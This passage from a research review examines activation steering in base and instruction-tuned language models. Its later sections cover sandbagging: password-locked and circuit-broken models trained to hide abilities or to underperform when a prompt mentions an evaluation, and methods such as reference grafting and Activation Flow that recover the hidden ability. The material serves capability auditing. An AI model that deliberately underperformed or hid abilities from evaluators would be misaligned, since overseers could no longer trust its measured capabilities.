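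The system was not trained to pass on answers, and it probably conveys little more than what kind of step comes next. But on a hard problem, choosing the right kind of step can be a large part of the solution. The steered score therefore measures what the two models can do together, and the best score the base model could reach without the second model's help may be lower. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning are clearer evidence of a base model's own ability, because their base models had no help from a second model while answering.

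### A direction that works only after post-training

Venhoff and colleagues did not steer the finished reasoning models, so they did not measure how much steering could add after training. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) steered one such model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They measured how often it backtracked, which means abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another, often after writing "Wait". They did not measure how often it was right.

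The team had the reasoning model write solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. They ran the same text through the reasoning model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B. They extracted one vector from each model by taking the mean activation from around 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracting the overall mean.

The vector from the base model made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and worked about as well as the reasoning model's own vector. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74. But neither vector made the base model backtrack.

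The base model apparently represents something that tends to come before backtracking in text, perhaps something like doubt, but doesn't backtrack in response. Ward and colleagues conclude that training put an existing representation to a new use. This goes against the argument for smaller gains, because in this case post-training made a model more responsive to the same vector. Someone who steered only the base model would have concluded that the vector had no effect on backtracking.

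When the team checked which output tokens the base model's vector directly favoured, backtracking words such as "wait" did not stand out, so the vector didn't work simply by making those words more likely. Random noise increased backtracking a little, but much less than the vector did. The vector's direction was also active in a lot of text where no backtracking followed, so it is probably only one of several signals involved.

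This result is compatible with the one from Venhoff and colleagues. Their October test included the same two models, and steering mostly failed to rebuild the reasoning model, recovering only 1.8 of the 52 points between them on MATH500. Counting words such as "wait" can also miss some backtracking. In the quadratic problem, the steered Qwen model wrote that its answer seemed too low and then went back over its work, which a count of "wait" and "hmm" would have missed. Ward and colleagues tested only one reasoning model, and more backtracking does not necessarily mean more correct answers.

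### Following instructions and acting as an assistant

Steering can also reproduce some of the simpler effects of instruction tuning. Stolfo and colleagues extracted vectors for instructions such as writing in lowercase or replying in JSON, a structured data format, and first tested the vectors on four tuned models. When the prompt didn't mention the instruction, the models complied by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt included it, the models already complied 60% to 90% of the time, and steering noticeably improved compliance in only two of the four.

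The written instruction left little room for steering to improve the results, much as example questions in the prompt did on TruthfulQA. Still, when the team asked one of the models, Phi-3, to answer in at most one, two, three, four or five sentences, adding a vector for brevity made it keep to each limit more often.

They then applied vectors from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 to the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter base versions. The vectors made both base models follow format instructions more often. In the smaller model, they worked better than vectors extracted from the base model itself. The trained vectors for mathematics transferred much less well from tuned to base models.

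A plausible explanation is that any base model can write in lowercase but may only weakly represent having been told to, and the tuned model's vector supplies a clearer representation. If so, the base model already had the writing skill, and tuning improved recognition of the request. The base model follows instructions better with the vector, but this doesn't show that it can solve harder problems.

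A LessWrong post, *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, goes further and tries to reproduce a whole chat assistant. Its author froze Qwen3-4B-Base and trained vectors for all 36 layers, using the same objective as instruction tuning on example conversations. One vector per layer requires about 92,000 trainable numbers, but the best results came from three per layer, or about 276,000 numbers.

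Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, graded the steered model's responses to 25 conversational tasks for instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and ending turns properly. The best versions came close to the official tuned model, and their main weakness was ending turns. The author's preferred version, trained on only 1,250 examples, could usually manage six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages too. Two of the eleven training runs produced gibberish.

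The vectors had so few parameters and so little training data that they probably mostly drew out behaviour the base model had already learned. That is less surprising for a recent base model, whose pretraining text may well include many conversations with AI assistants. The result supports the idea that post-training draws out an assistant's manner. But the test is small and easy, with questions such as the capital of France, so it can't show whether steering also reproduces the harder skills that post-training improves.

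### Finding step-by-step reasoning without examples of it

All the vectors so far in this section came from examples of the desired behaviour. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) found a vector without using such examples. They trained vectors of fixed length at an early layer to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The training used no correct answers and no text from a stronger model. The idea is that a small change with a large effect probably acts on something the network already uses.

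They applied this to Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, with a single arithmetic prompt. The prompt gave one solved example without working, in which a = 6 + 2, b = 3 + 7 and their product is 80. It then asked for the product when a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. Of the 32 vectors they trained, 7 made the model reason step by step. With one of these, the model first repeated 80, then explained its working, adding each pair and reaching the correct answer, 99. On the same task with other numbers, this vector raised accuracy from 11% to 63%.

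The training never used the correct answers, so the vector is very unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic. The result is therefore some of the clearest evidence that a base model can have an ability it doesn't display, although it comes from one vector on one narrow task. The starting score of 11% was also artificially low, because the example in the prompt encouraged the model to answer without showing its working. Simply asking the model to show its working might have helped just as much. Tuned models often do this by default, so this is the kind of gain that instruction tuning is most likely to provide already, leaving less for steering to add.

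## Whether tuned models respond less to steering

A small gain from steering a tuned model can mean either that the model had little room to improve or that it responded weakly to the vector. If the vector barely changes the output, the result isn't evidence for or against hidden ability.

A steering vector can change many answers without raising the score. In one test on 300 medical cases in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering corrected 29 wrong answers and made 49 correct ones wrong, so accuracy fell by 6.7 points. This happened even though the model's activations contained signs of when it was going wrong. To interpret a small gain, we need to know how much steering changed the model's behaviour and whether it did so in the intended way.

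### Steering towards a topic

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) measured responsiveness directly in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They tried to make models write about 60 concepts, such as carrots, golf and the colour blue, in reply to general prompts such as "Tell a story". The models can write about these concepts when asked, so failing to do so here can't mean they lack the ability.

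The team used the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and of SmolLM3 with 3 billion. For each concept, they compared activations on 400 sentences about it with those on sentences about other concepts. They then steered the models with Inference-Time Intervention, the mean-difference vectors of Panickssery and colleagues, and Linear AcT, which rescales and shifts the activations so that their overall distribution matches the one for the target concept.

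Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 responses of up to 100 tokens. A language model scored them from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, fluency, and relevance to the prompt. Its concept scores exactly matched a person's on 992 of about 1,200 responses.

Steering made the base models write about the concept, but often damaged the text. One steered SmolLM3 model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." The tuned models stayed fluent and followed the prompt, but their concept scores were barely higher than without steering, and most of their responses looked the same as unsteered ones. Naming the concept in the prompt and light fine-tuning both worked well, so the tuned models could have scored much higher on this test than they did with steering.

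The difference between base and tuned models was smaller when Macocco and colleagues steered them away from toxic language. Steering usually made the tuned models at least slightly less toxic, and it worked better than prompting or fine-tuning. Larger Qwen models responded less to steering on both tasks. The researchers suggest that larger models may have stronger tendencies, which are harder to change.

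The study didn't include a capability benchmark, so it doesn't show whether a vector for careful reasoning would also fail. The team turned off the tuned models' extended thinking mode, where such a vector might have helped most. They computed every tuned model's vectors from one fixed exchange, in which the user writes "Tell me something" and the assistant replies with a sentence about the concept. A vector from that exchange may not work well when the user asks for something specific. The paper recommends searching for the best steering settings but describes such a search only for fine-tuning, so the steering strength may have been too low for the tuned models.

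Some evidence suggests that the fixed exchange isn't the main problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared seven kinds of prompt for extracting vectors. The vectors pointed in different directions but tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. However, the paper compared prompts, so it doesn't explain why a base model and its tuned version would differ.

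### Steering towards analogies

Xu (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *From Geometry to Behavior*. Xu tried to steer models to explain things by analogy, such as comparing the start of an internet connection to knocking on a door before a conversation. Each steering vector was extracted from pairs of prompts, one asking for an analogy and one for a technical explanation, and tested on 300 new topics. Another language model scored the responses from 1 to 5 for analogy quality, fluency and instruction following. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which stays low if any one of them is low.

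The table shows the best overall score each model reached with steering, followed by analogy scores for the tuned models only. The last column shows the points gained from steering as a share of the points gained by asking for an analogy in the prompt. This is a rough estimate of responsiveness that uses the prompted score as the ceiling.

| Model | Steered base, overall | Steered tuned, overall | Tuned, analogy quality without → with steering | Tuned, analogy quality when prompted | Share of prompting gain captured |
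|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 2.88 → 3.30 | 3.96 | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 2.74 → 3.53 | 4.38 | 48% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 2.62 → 3.47 | 4.48 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.79 → 3.03 | 3.58 | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 2.85 → 3.21 | 3.69 | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 2.66 → 3.46 | 4.24 | 51% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 2.62 → 2.98 | 4.36 | 21% |

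Steering improved the analogies of all seven tuned models, and the effect did not shrink steadily as model size increased. The effect may be larger than the table suggests. When 15 people rated a sample of responses from three of the tuned models, the averages were 1.32 without steering, 3.16 with steering and 3.80 with prompting. By those ratings, steering produced about 74% as much improvement as prompting.

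Xu argues that every base model has a direction for analogies, but that the direction becomes usable only as the model sees instructions during training. The Gemma scores are weak evidence for this because the base models scored only about 1.2 for following instructions. With that score, a response with perfect marks for analogy and fluency would still get only 2.4 overall, and the tuned models scored at least 3.0 without steering. Most of the difference between the base and tuned models could therefore come from the base models' failure to answer the question.

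The Qwen base models are a better test because they can follow instructions. With steering, the 14-billion-parameter base model did almost as well as its tuned version. Xu attributes this to instruction data in Qwen's pretraining, which Gemma's lacked. But according to Xu, Llama's pretraining also lacked instruction data, and its base model still scored well above the Gemma ones. With only three model families, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

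Xu also measured how far steering shifted the models' next-token probabilities, a measure that doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. The KL divergence was 0.094 for the tuned Gemma-2-9B at its best layer and at most 0.018 for its base model at any layer. This agrees with the 2023 truthfulness tests, where steering shifted Alpaca and Vicuna further than their base model and raised their scores more. But steering can help even when the shift is small. The tuned Qwen-2.5-32B's analogies improved with a divergence of only 0.004.

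### What could reconcile the two studies

One likely reason the results differ is that Xu searched for the best settings for each model, trying every layer and several strengths. The tuned Gemma models did best at a strength of 1 and collapsed at 1.5, while the tuned Qwen models were still improving at 2, the highest strength tested. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found a similar rise and fall across 50 behaviours, with large differences between kinds of behaviour. Using one setting for all models can easily be too weak for some and too strong for others.

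The studies also took their vectors from different kinds of text. Xu recorded activations at the end of a prompt that asked for an analogy, so the vector probably represents having received that request, and tuned models are trained extensively to act on requests. The vectors in the carrot experiments came from sentences about carrots, which a tuned model may represent as a topic without going on to write about it. The backtracking direction, which had an effect only after post-training, also shows that a model can represent something without acting on it.

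Analogies are also easier to fit into an answer, because a model can explain almost anything with an analogy and still do what the user asked. Steering the model towards carrots, however, conflicts with a prompt like "Explain a belief".

Differences in scoring make the disagreement look larger than it is. The concept score in the carrot experiments doesn't measure grammar, so a base model that repeats "carrot" can score well. Xu's overall score would heavily penalise the same text. In both studies, steered tuned models wrote better text than steered base models.

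Different stages of post-training may also have opposite effects on steerability. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) applied an honesty-steering method to the public checkpoints of Olmo 3. The base model scored 0.0 for steerability. Among the checkpoints leading to the Instruct model, the score was 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 at the end. Among those leading to the Think model, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. These results come from one model family and one steering method, but they suggest that knowing a model is tuned isn't enough to predict how it will respond to steering. A model may need some instruction tuning before a vector has a useful effect, and later preference training may then make it less responsive.

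Neither main study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them matters most.

### Extracted and trained vectors

None of the three methods in the carrot experiments trains on the model's output. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows how much such training can matter. Gröger, Wen and Brbić trained one vector per layer on examples of a target behaviour and compared it with three kinds of extracted vector, added in the same places. They tested nine behaviours on 18 models, 14 of them instruction-tuned. They chose the steering strength on 200 instructions and tested on 800 others. The table shows how well the models adopted each kind of behaviour.

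| Kind of behaviour | Example | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | Answering in a given language | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Transformations | Copying the input | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Arbitrary mappings | Using a made-up lookup table | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| All nine | | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The transformations are the clearest case. These models can already copy text, yet the best extracted vector almost never made them copy, while the trained vectors usually did. An experimenter who had tried only extracted vectors might have concluded that the models couldn't copy. The mappings don't show a missed ability of this kind, because a made-up table couldn't have been in the model beforehand. The trained vectors must have added it, which is another counterexample to the premise that steering only amplifies what the model already contains.

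Further measurements suggest that extracted vectors fail so often because a vector can point in roughly the right direction and still be too far off in angle or length to work well. Turning a trained vector by up to 34 degrees preserved at least 90% of its effect, but turning it by about 50 degrees halved the effect. For the four traits, turning it towards the vector for a different trait halved the effect at only 26 degrees. Scaling the vector to 0.61 or 1.86 times its trained length also roughly halved its effect.

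Trained steering vectors still worked after post-training. Gröger and colleagues trained new vectors at each of 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from early pretraining to the final tuned model, and tested them on 17 tasks, including science questions and common-sense reasoning. From the second checkpoint on, the vectors came within 1 percentage point of LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning. This was true of the base model and the supervised, preference-trained and final versions.

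Across all 18 models, the vectors raised average accuracy on these tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, removing a third of the errors. Most of the models were already tuned, so post-training had left room for improvement. The gain doesn't measure hidden ability alone, because the vectors were trained on labelled examples. In tasks such as text classification, some of the gain may come from learning which labels the test expects.

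*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a steering method trained to imitate a prompt's effect on a model's activations. Applied at every layer, the method changed three tuned models' traits more than the prompt itself did, though it didn't reproduce every kind of written instruction equally well. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that instruction tuning makes a model resistant to steering in general.

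### Models that correct themselves while steered

A vector can also work at first and then lose its effect as the model recovers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five tuned models to explain ordinary things while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still on.

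The 70-billion-parameter model restarted in only 7.4% of steered responses and improved its answer in only 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved theirs in less than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering.

The team tested whether the model restarts because it detects the steering or because of the off-topic text it has already produced. They had the unsteered model continue the beginnings of steered responses. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. Its corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. So the model doesn't need to detect the vector to restart, and the vector makes recovery harder.

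Under continued steering, the text after a natural correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 after an equally long on-topic opening supplied by the team and 8.7 with no opening. The score may be higher after a correction because the corrective wording is better context, or because the model is counteracting the vector internally.

Self-correction probably doesn't explain why steering failed to make tuned models write about carrots, because it is too rare and most of those responses never went off topic. The self-correction experiments also show that tuned models can respond strongly to steering. Without steering, their answers averaged 88 to 92 out of 100. McKenzie and colleagues then adjusted the strength of each vector until the first attempts averaged about 30, even with the largest model. This supports the suspicion that the carrot vectors were too weak.

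The study included no base models, so it can't show whether instruction tuning causes the self-correction. It also steered models only towards something irrelevant, and a vector that helps the model answer the question might not provoke a correction.

### Overriding a habit and drawing out an ability

Examples in the prompt can also steer a model, and researchers have compared their effects on base and tuned versions more directly. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of such examples. One is to draw out an ability, such as answering science questions. The other is to make the model set aside its usual expectations, for instance to use one person's earlier answers to predict how that person will answer a survey.

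Instruction tuning mostly hurt the second use. Across three model families and many tasks, tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On eight ordinary capability tests with the same kind of prompt, tuned models were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models strong priors that examples can't easily override, or may train them too heavily on tasks with one right answer.

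Earlier work suggests the same. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on prompts whose examples had swapped labels, such as positive statements labeled negative. The tuned Flan-PaLM models followed the swapped labels no better than chance, and less well than the base models did.

Examples can still help tuned models with capability. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that tuned models matched or beat their bases on GSM8K only when the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, the base models did better, by as much as 32.67 points for Llama3-70B. Sinii and colleagues reported near-zero base scores on the same benchmark, so scores also depend on prompts and grading. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), however, reports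 that examples lowered a tuned model's scores on a conversation test. When the examples contained only questions, the model sometimes answered them in addition to the actual question.

Steering a model to write about carrots when nobody has mentioned them overrides its usual response, whereas steering it to reason more carefully pushes it towards something the question already calls for. If vectors behave at all like examples in the prompt, the carrot experiments probably underestimate how well steering can raise a tuned model's capability. This is only an analogy, since examples and vectors affect the model through different mechanisms.

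Steering that reinforces the user's request does produce gains in tuned models. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) introduced DIRECTER, which makes the model pay more attention to the instruction by scaling some of the instruction tokens' attention keys rather than adding a vector. At each step, it accepts the steered model's top token only if the original model gave that token at least half the probability it gave its own top token. Otherwise, it steers fewer layers and tries again.

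DIRECTER raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of instruction-following tests from 70.0% to 76.5%. One test required answers to grade-school math problems in a particular format. The share of answers in the right format rose from 79.2% to 99.1%, and the share that were correct rose from 82.7% to 86.9%. Putting a few examples in the prompt did about as well, with 98.9% and 87.1%, so the results on this test don't show that DIRECTER brought out any ability that ordinary prompting would have missed.

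A poor steering method can hide such gains. At their standard settings, two older attention-steering methods achieved nearly perfect formatting but cut mathematics accuracy to below 50%. The benefit of DIRECTER also didn't fall steadily as model size increased. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it removed about 9% of the remaining errors for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10% for a 14-billion-parameter one, but it barely helped a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Kang and Kim tested only tuned models, so their results don't show whether base models would have gained more.

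### Training a model to respond

Developers can also make a model more responsive to steering during pretraining. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Steerable by Design*) gave their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, a separate input for steering. This input described features of the upcoming text, such as its topic, so the model learned to rely on it when predicting tokens. The team also spliced together pieces of different documents, which made the earlier text a less reliable guide to what came next and the separate input more useful. Users steer the finished model by setting the features directly or describing the desired behaviour in a sentence.

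The team compared Mancelle-3B with a tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size. In the Pythia model, mean-difference vectors came close to the same steering effect only at strengths that ruined the text. Prompts also cancelled little of the steering in Mancelle-3B, which kept 88% to 92% of the effect after an automated search for prompts that would cancel it. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was steered by an ordinary prompt, kept 26%. Vectors added directly to the residual stream could still undo much of the steering.

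A smaller experiment gives a cleaner comparison because its two models, each with about 400 million parameters, had the same training data and recipe. The model with the separate input again responded much more strongly to steering. Responsiveness therefore depends partly on how developers build and train a model, and it needn't rise or fall with ability. For example, Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, slightly below the 38.6% of the tuned Pythia model that was much harder to steer.

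## Steering models trained to hide an ability

If post-training suppresses an ability without erasing it, steering can have more room to raise capability than it had before. Researchers create this situation deliberately with locked models, which are trained to use an ability only when a certain condition holds. They can measure the ability by meeting the condition, then test which methods recover it when the condition isn't met.

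### How researchers lock and unlock a model

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) describe the usual way to train a model to hide an ability in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They collected answers to the same kinds of problem from a strong model and a much weaker one. They then added a password to the problems with strong answers, but not to those with weak answers, and trained the strong model on the mixture. The resulting model gives its best answers when the prompt includes the password and imitates the weaker model otherwise. Because the password contains no information about the task, the difference between the scores with and without it is a fair measure of how much ability the model is hiding.

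The team then tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning them without the password. On tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too. Reinforcement learning was less reliable, especially when the locked model almost never succeeded.

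Later work at the UK AI Security Institute supports the result for fine-tuning. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, they found that training on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored the performance of locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while prompting was unreliable. Training raised one locked model's score on a set of hacking challenges by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. Fine-tuning can therefore raise a score by more than the lock lowered it, so its gains don't measure the hidden ability exactly.

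### Where adding a vector failed

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on locked models. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, prompting and fine-tuning both brought out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but adding a steering vector did not, and only fine-tuning worked on code. According to another later paper, steering failed mainly on the benchmark's harder models. Hofstätter's team made those by circuit-breaking, a further round of training that disrupts the model's internal representation whenever the password is missing.

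*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the benchmark's Mistral models. The table shows accuracy without the password.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
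| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) on a few examples | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Switching off selected attention heads | 57.6% | 51.4% | 61.1% | 36.8% |

On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompting beat fine-tuning on a few examples, so fine-tuning isn't always the stronger method when data is scarce. The method in the last row edits activations. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for heads whose activity became less correlated with that of related heads when the model underperformed, and set their output to zero at the last token of the prompt. This supplies no information about the questions, yet it did at least as well as LoRA on all four models. The poor results for added vectors therefore don't rule out unlocking a model by editing its activations.

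### Reference grafting

In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King introduced a different kind of edit in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They record a model's activations when it performs honestly, for instance with the password, and when it underperforms. The difference between the two means gives a direction v, which they scale to length 1. They then set the activation's coordinate along v to its average honest value, t:

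h becomes h − (h·v)v + tv

The first subtraction removes the activation's component along v, and the last term replaces it with the honest value, t. If t is 10, an activation with a coordinate of 3 moves by 7 and one with a coordinate of 6 moves by 4. Ordinary steering would move both by the same amount. Grafting leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged, and t is the same for every question, so the edit can't contain the answers.

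Le and colleagues grafted at five layers, chosen one at a time to bring the locked model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and honest accuracy on new science questions. Four of the eleven show the pattern:

| Locked model | Gap | Recovered by grafting | Recovered by setting the coordinate to zero | Recovered by fine-tuning |
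|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 points | 98% | 34% | 102% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82 points | 96% | 68% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 96 points | 100% | 101% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 points | 94% | 6% | 100% |

In these models, the edit has little effect until it passes a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate is about −28 when the model is locked and +68 when it is honest. Accuracy stayed low until the grafted value was about 61% of the way between them, or roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Zero is only 29% of the way, which explains why setting the coordinate to zero did so little. Adding half the average difference would bring a typical activation only to +20, so an experimenter who stopped there would see almost none of the 80 points of headroom.

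The method also worked on the models released with *The Elicitation Game*. It recovered 94% of the gap for the locked Mistral base model, 99% for the locked instruct version and 44% for Gemma-2-9B. Instruction tuning before the lock evidently didn't stop steering from working on Mistral. On code, grafting recovered 92% or more in three models specialised for programming, but only 39% in the general-purpose Qwen3-4B, where it also damaged the output. The team created these code locks itself, so the results don't directly overturn the benchmark's finding that only fine-tuning worked on code.

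The difficulty for an evaluator is getting the honest activations. Two honest and two underperforming examples were enough to recover 97% of the gap in the two models tested. The examples can come from a different subject than the one being tested, since a direction extracted from grade-school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But they must come from a model with the same kind of lock. A direction from a model prompted to answer badly recovered about 0% when the lock was trained into the weights. A reference built without the password recovered only about 28% on hazardous-knowledge questions.

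### Why the layer matters

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, asked when a graft at a single layer is enough. In their account, the early layers write a signal to underperform into one direction of the residual stream, and a later layer reads it and determines the answer. A graft made too early fails because later layers write the signal again, and one made too late fails because the answer is already determined.

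They tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some were prompted to answer badly, some were password-locked, and others had learned through reinforcement learning to answer wrongly when the prompt mentioned an evaluation. A single-layer graft recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The layer where the locked model wrote the signal most strongly was a good guide to the best layer for the graft (a correlation of 0.84).

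The five failures had different causes. In one Qwen run, the model began settling on an answer before it had finished writing the signal. Grafting one layer recovered 44% of the gap, grafting five recovered 76%, and grafting every layer in the range tested recovered 95%. In one Mistral run, these two steps overlapped across many layers, and grafting all of them recovered only 16%. A single edit unlocked other Mistral models with the same kind of password lock, so the training recipe alone doesn't determine how well steering will work.

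### Circuit-breaking

Circuit-breaking deliberately creates that overlap. After locking a model, the researchers train it again on inputs with and without the password. This training keeps the activations as they were when the password is present, and changes their direction across a middle band of layers when it is absent. Each layer in the band then rewrites the whole state, so the next layer overwrites a correction made at the one before.

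In the 15 circuit-broken models that Tan and colleagues built, single-layer grafting had a median recovery of about 2% and never exceeded 70%. In the earlier study, grafting at several layers had a recovery of −11%, compared with 99% before circuit-breaking. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Accuracy with the password stayed within 4 points of the original model's, so the ability was still there. Steering and fine-tuning both failed even though the model had a lot of room to improve.

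Some circuit-broken models resist less well. On the base version from *The Elicitation Game*, Niyigaba's team reached about 60% by starting the model's answer for it or switching off attention heads, and LoRA came close. Results also depend on how the answers are scored. When Le and colleagues grafted a released circuit-broken model, its letter choices recovered 89% of the gap, but the text it wrote was often incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

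Tan and colleagues completely unlocked their circuit-broken models with another kind of edit. They stored what the attention heads compute from the password and inserted it at every layer while the model read a prompt without the password. This is mathematically equivalent to typing the password, so complete recovery is unsurprising. For an evaluator, the more useful result is that a made-up password in the same format worked about as well as the real one.

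### Steering from correct answers alone

*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) removes the need for honest activations. The evaluator needs the model's weights and a small set of questions with known answers. For each question, the method sets target scores, with the correct letter well above the others. It then searches for one shift, added at a single layer and the same for every question, that moves the model's scores towards these targets. At each small step, it calculates how changing the activations would change the scores, and moves only along the five directions that affect the scores most. The shifted activations then replace the honest ones in a graft.

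The team tested this on six locked models, three with trained password locks and three with only a prompt telling them to answer badly. With 40 labelled questions, Activation Flow raised mean accuracy on new questions from ARC-Easy, a grade-school science test, from 0.05 to 0.85. Fine-tuning on the same 40 questions reached 0.88, and the honest models scored 0.92. Activation Flow therefore recovered about 92% of the gap between the locked and honest models, and fine-tuning about 95%. On a second science test, which supplied none of the labelled questions, Activation Flow scored 0.68 and fine-tuning 0.73, against 0.79 for the honest models.

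The result is a trained vector, but the model can't have learned much science from the answers, because forty choices among four letters contain at most 80 bits. Nearly all of the gain must have come from knowledge the model already had. The method can still learn shortcuts. When the team fitted a shift to a single question on one of the password locks, the model answered 65 of 100 new questions with that question's answer letter.

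Activation Flow also unlocked two models on which grafting in real honest activations had failed at every layer. It reached 0.72 and 0.82 on them, while the honest graft reached at most 0.03. Its direction was almost at right angles to the honest one. A tuned model can thus respond to one vector and hardly at all to another, even when both are meant to unlock the same ability. Gröger and colleagues found much the same when they compared trained and extracted vectors.

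### Losses without a password

Training can also suppress knowledge without a password. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about invented authors, then trained the models to "forget" a few of those authors. They used DPO, which is also common in ordinary post-training, to make the models prefer replies such as "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B's score on the unlearned facts fell from 93 to about 3 when it had learned and unlearned them in English. A single steering direction recovered 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2. The team found the direction by comparing each model's activations before and after unlearning, so an evaluator would need the earlier version of the model.

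Ordinary fine-tuning can lower scores by accident. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports a collapse on at least one benchmark in 13 of 14 cases. In one, medical training sharply reduced a Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), Jiang, Jiang and colleagues gave four chat models further instruction tuning on a series of new tasks. After one series, Llama-3-8B's average on four general tests fell by 10.7 points, from 50.7. The researchers think such losses occur mainly because the model applies the wrong internal function to a question, not because training has overwritten the right one. If they are right, steering might recover some of the lost performance. But further tuning doesn't always lower scores, and a larger Llama 2 model improved after two of the three series.

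### What carries over to ordinary tuned models

Locked models show that more post-training doesn't guarantee less headroom. But the researchers chose the size of the gap when they built the lock, so we can't use these models to estimate how much headroom ordinary instruction tuning leaves. With the password present, grafting left accuracy roughly unchanged, so it removed the lock and added nothing else, as we would expect from its design.

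The high recovery rates probably don't carry over either. A password lock can be a simple rule, so it's not surprising that one direction can often undo it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that abilities hidden for other reasons may depend on the context in more complicated ways. They also trained their models to perform well when given the password, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to reach. An ordinary tuned model that makes careless mistakes in algebra has no password that prevents them, so it has no ready source of honest activations. Activation Flow avoids this problem because it needs only correct answers, but we can't infer from its success on locked models how much it would add to a model that isn't hiding an ability.

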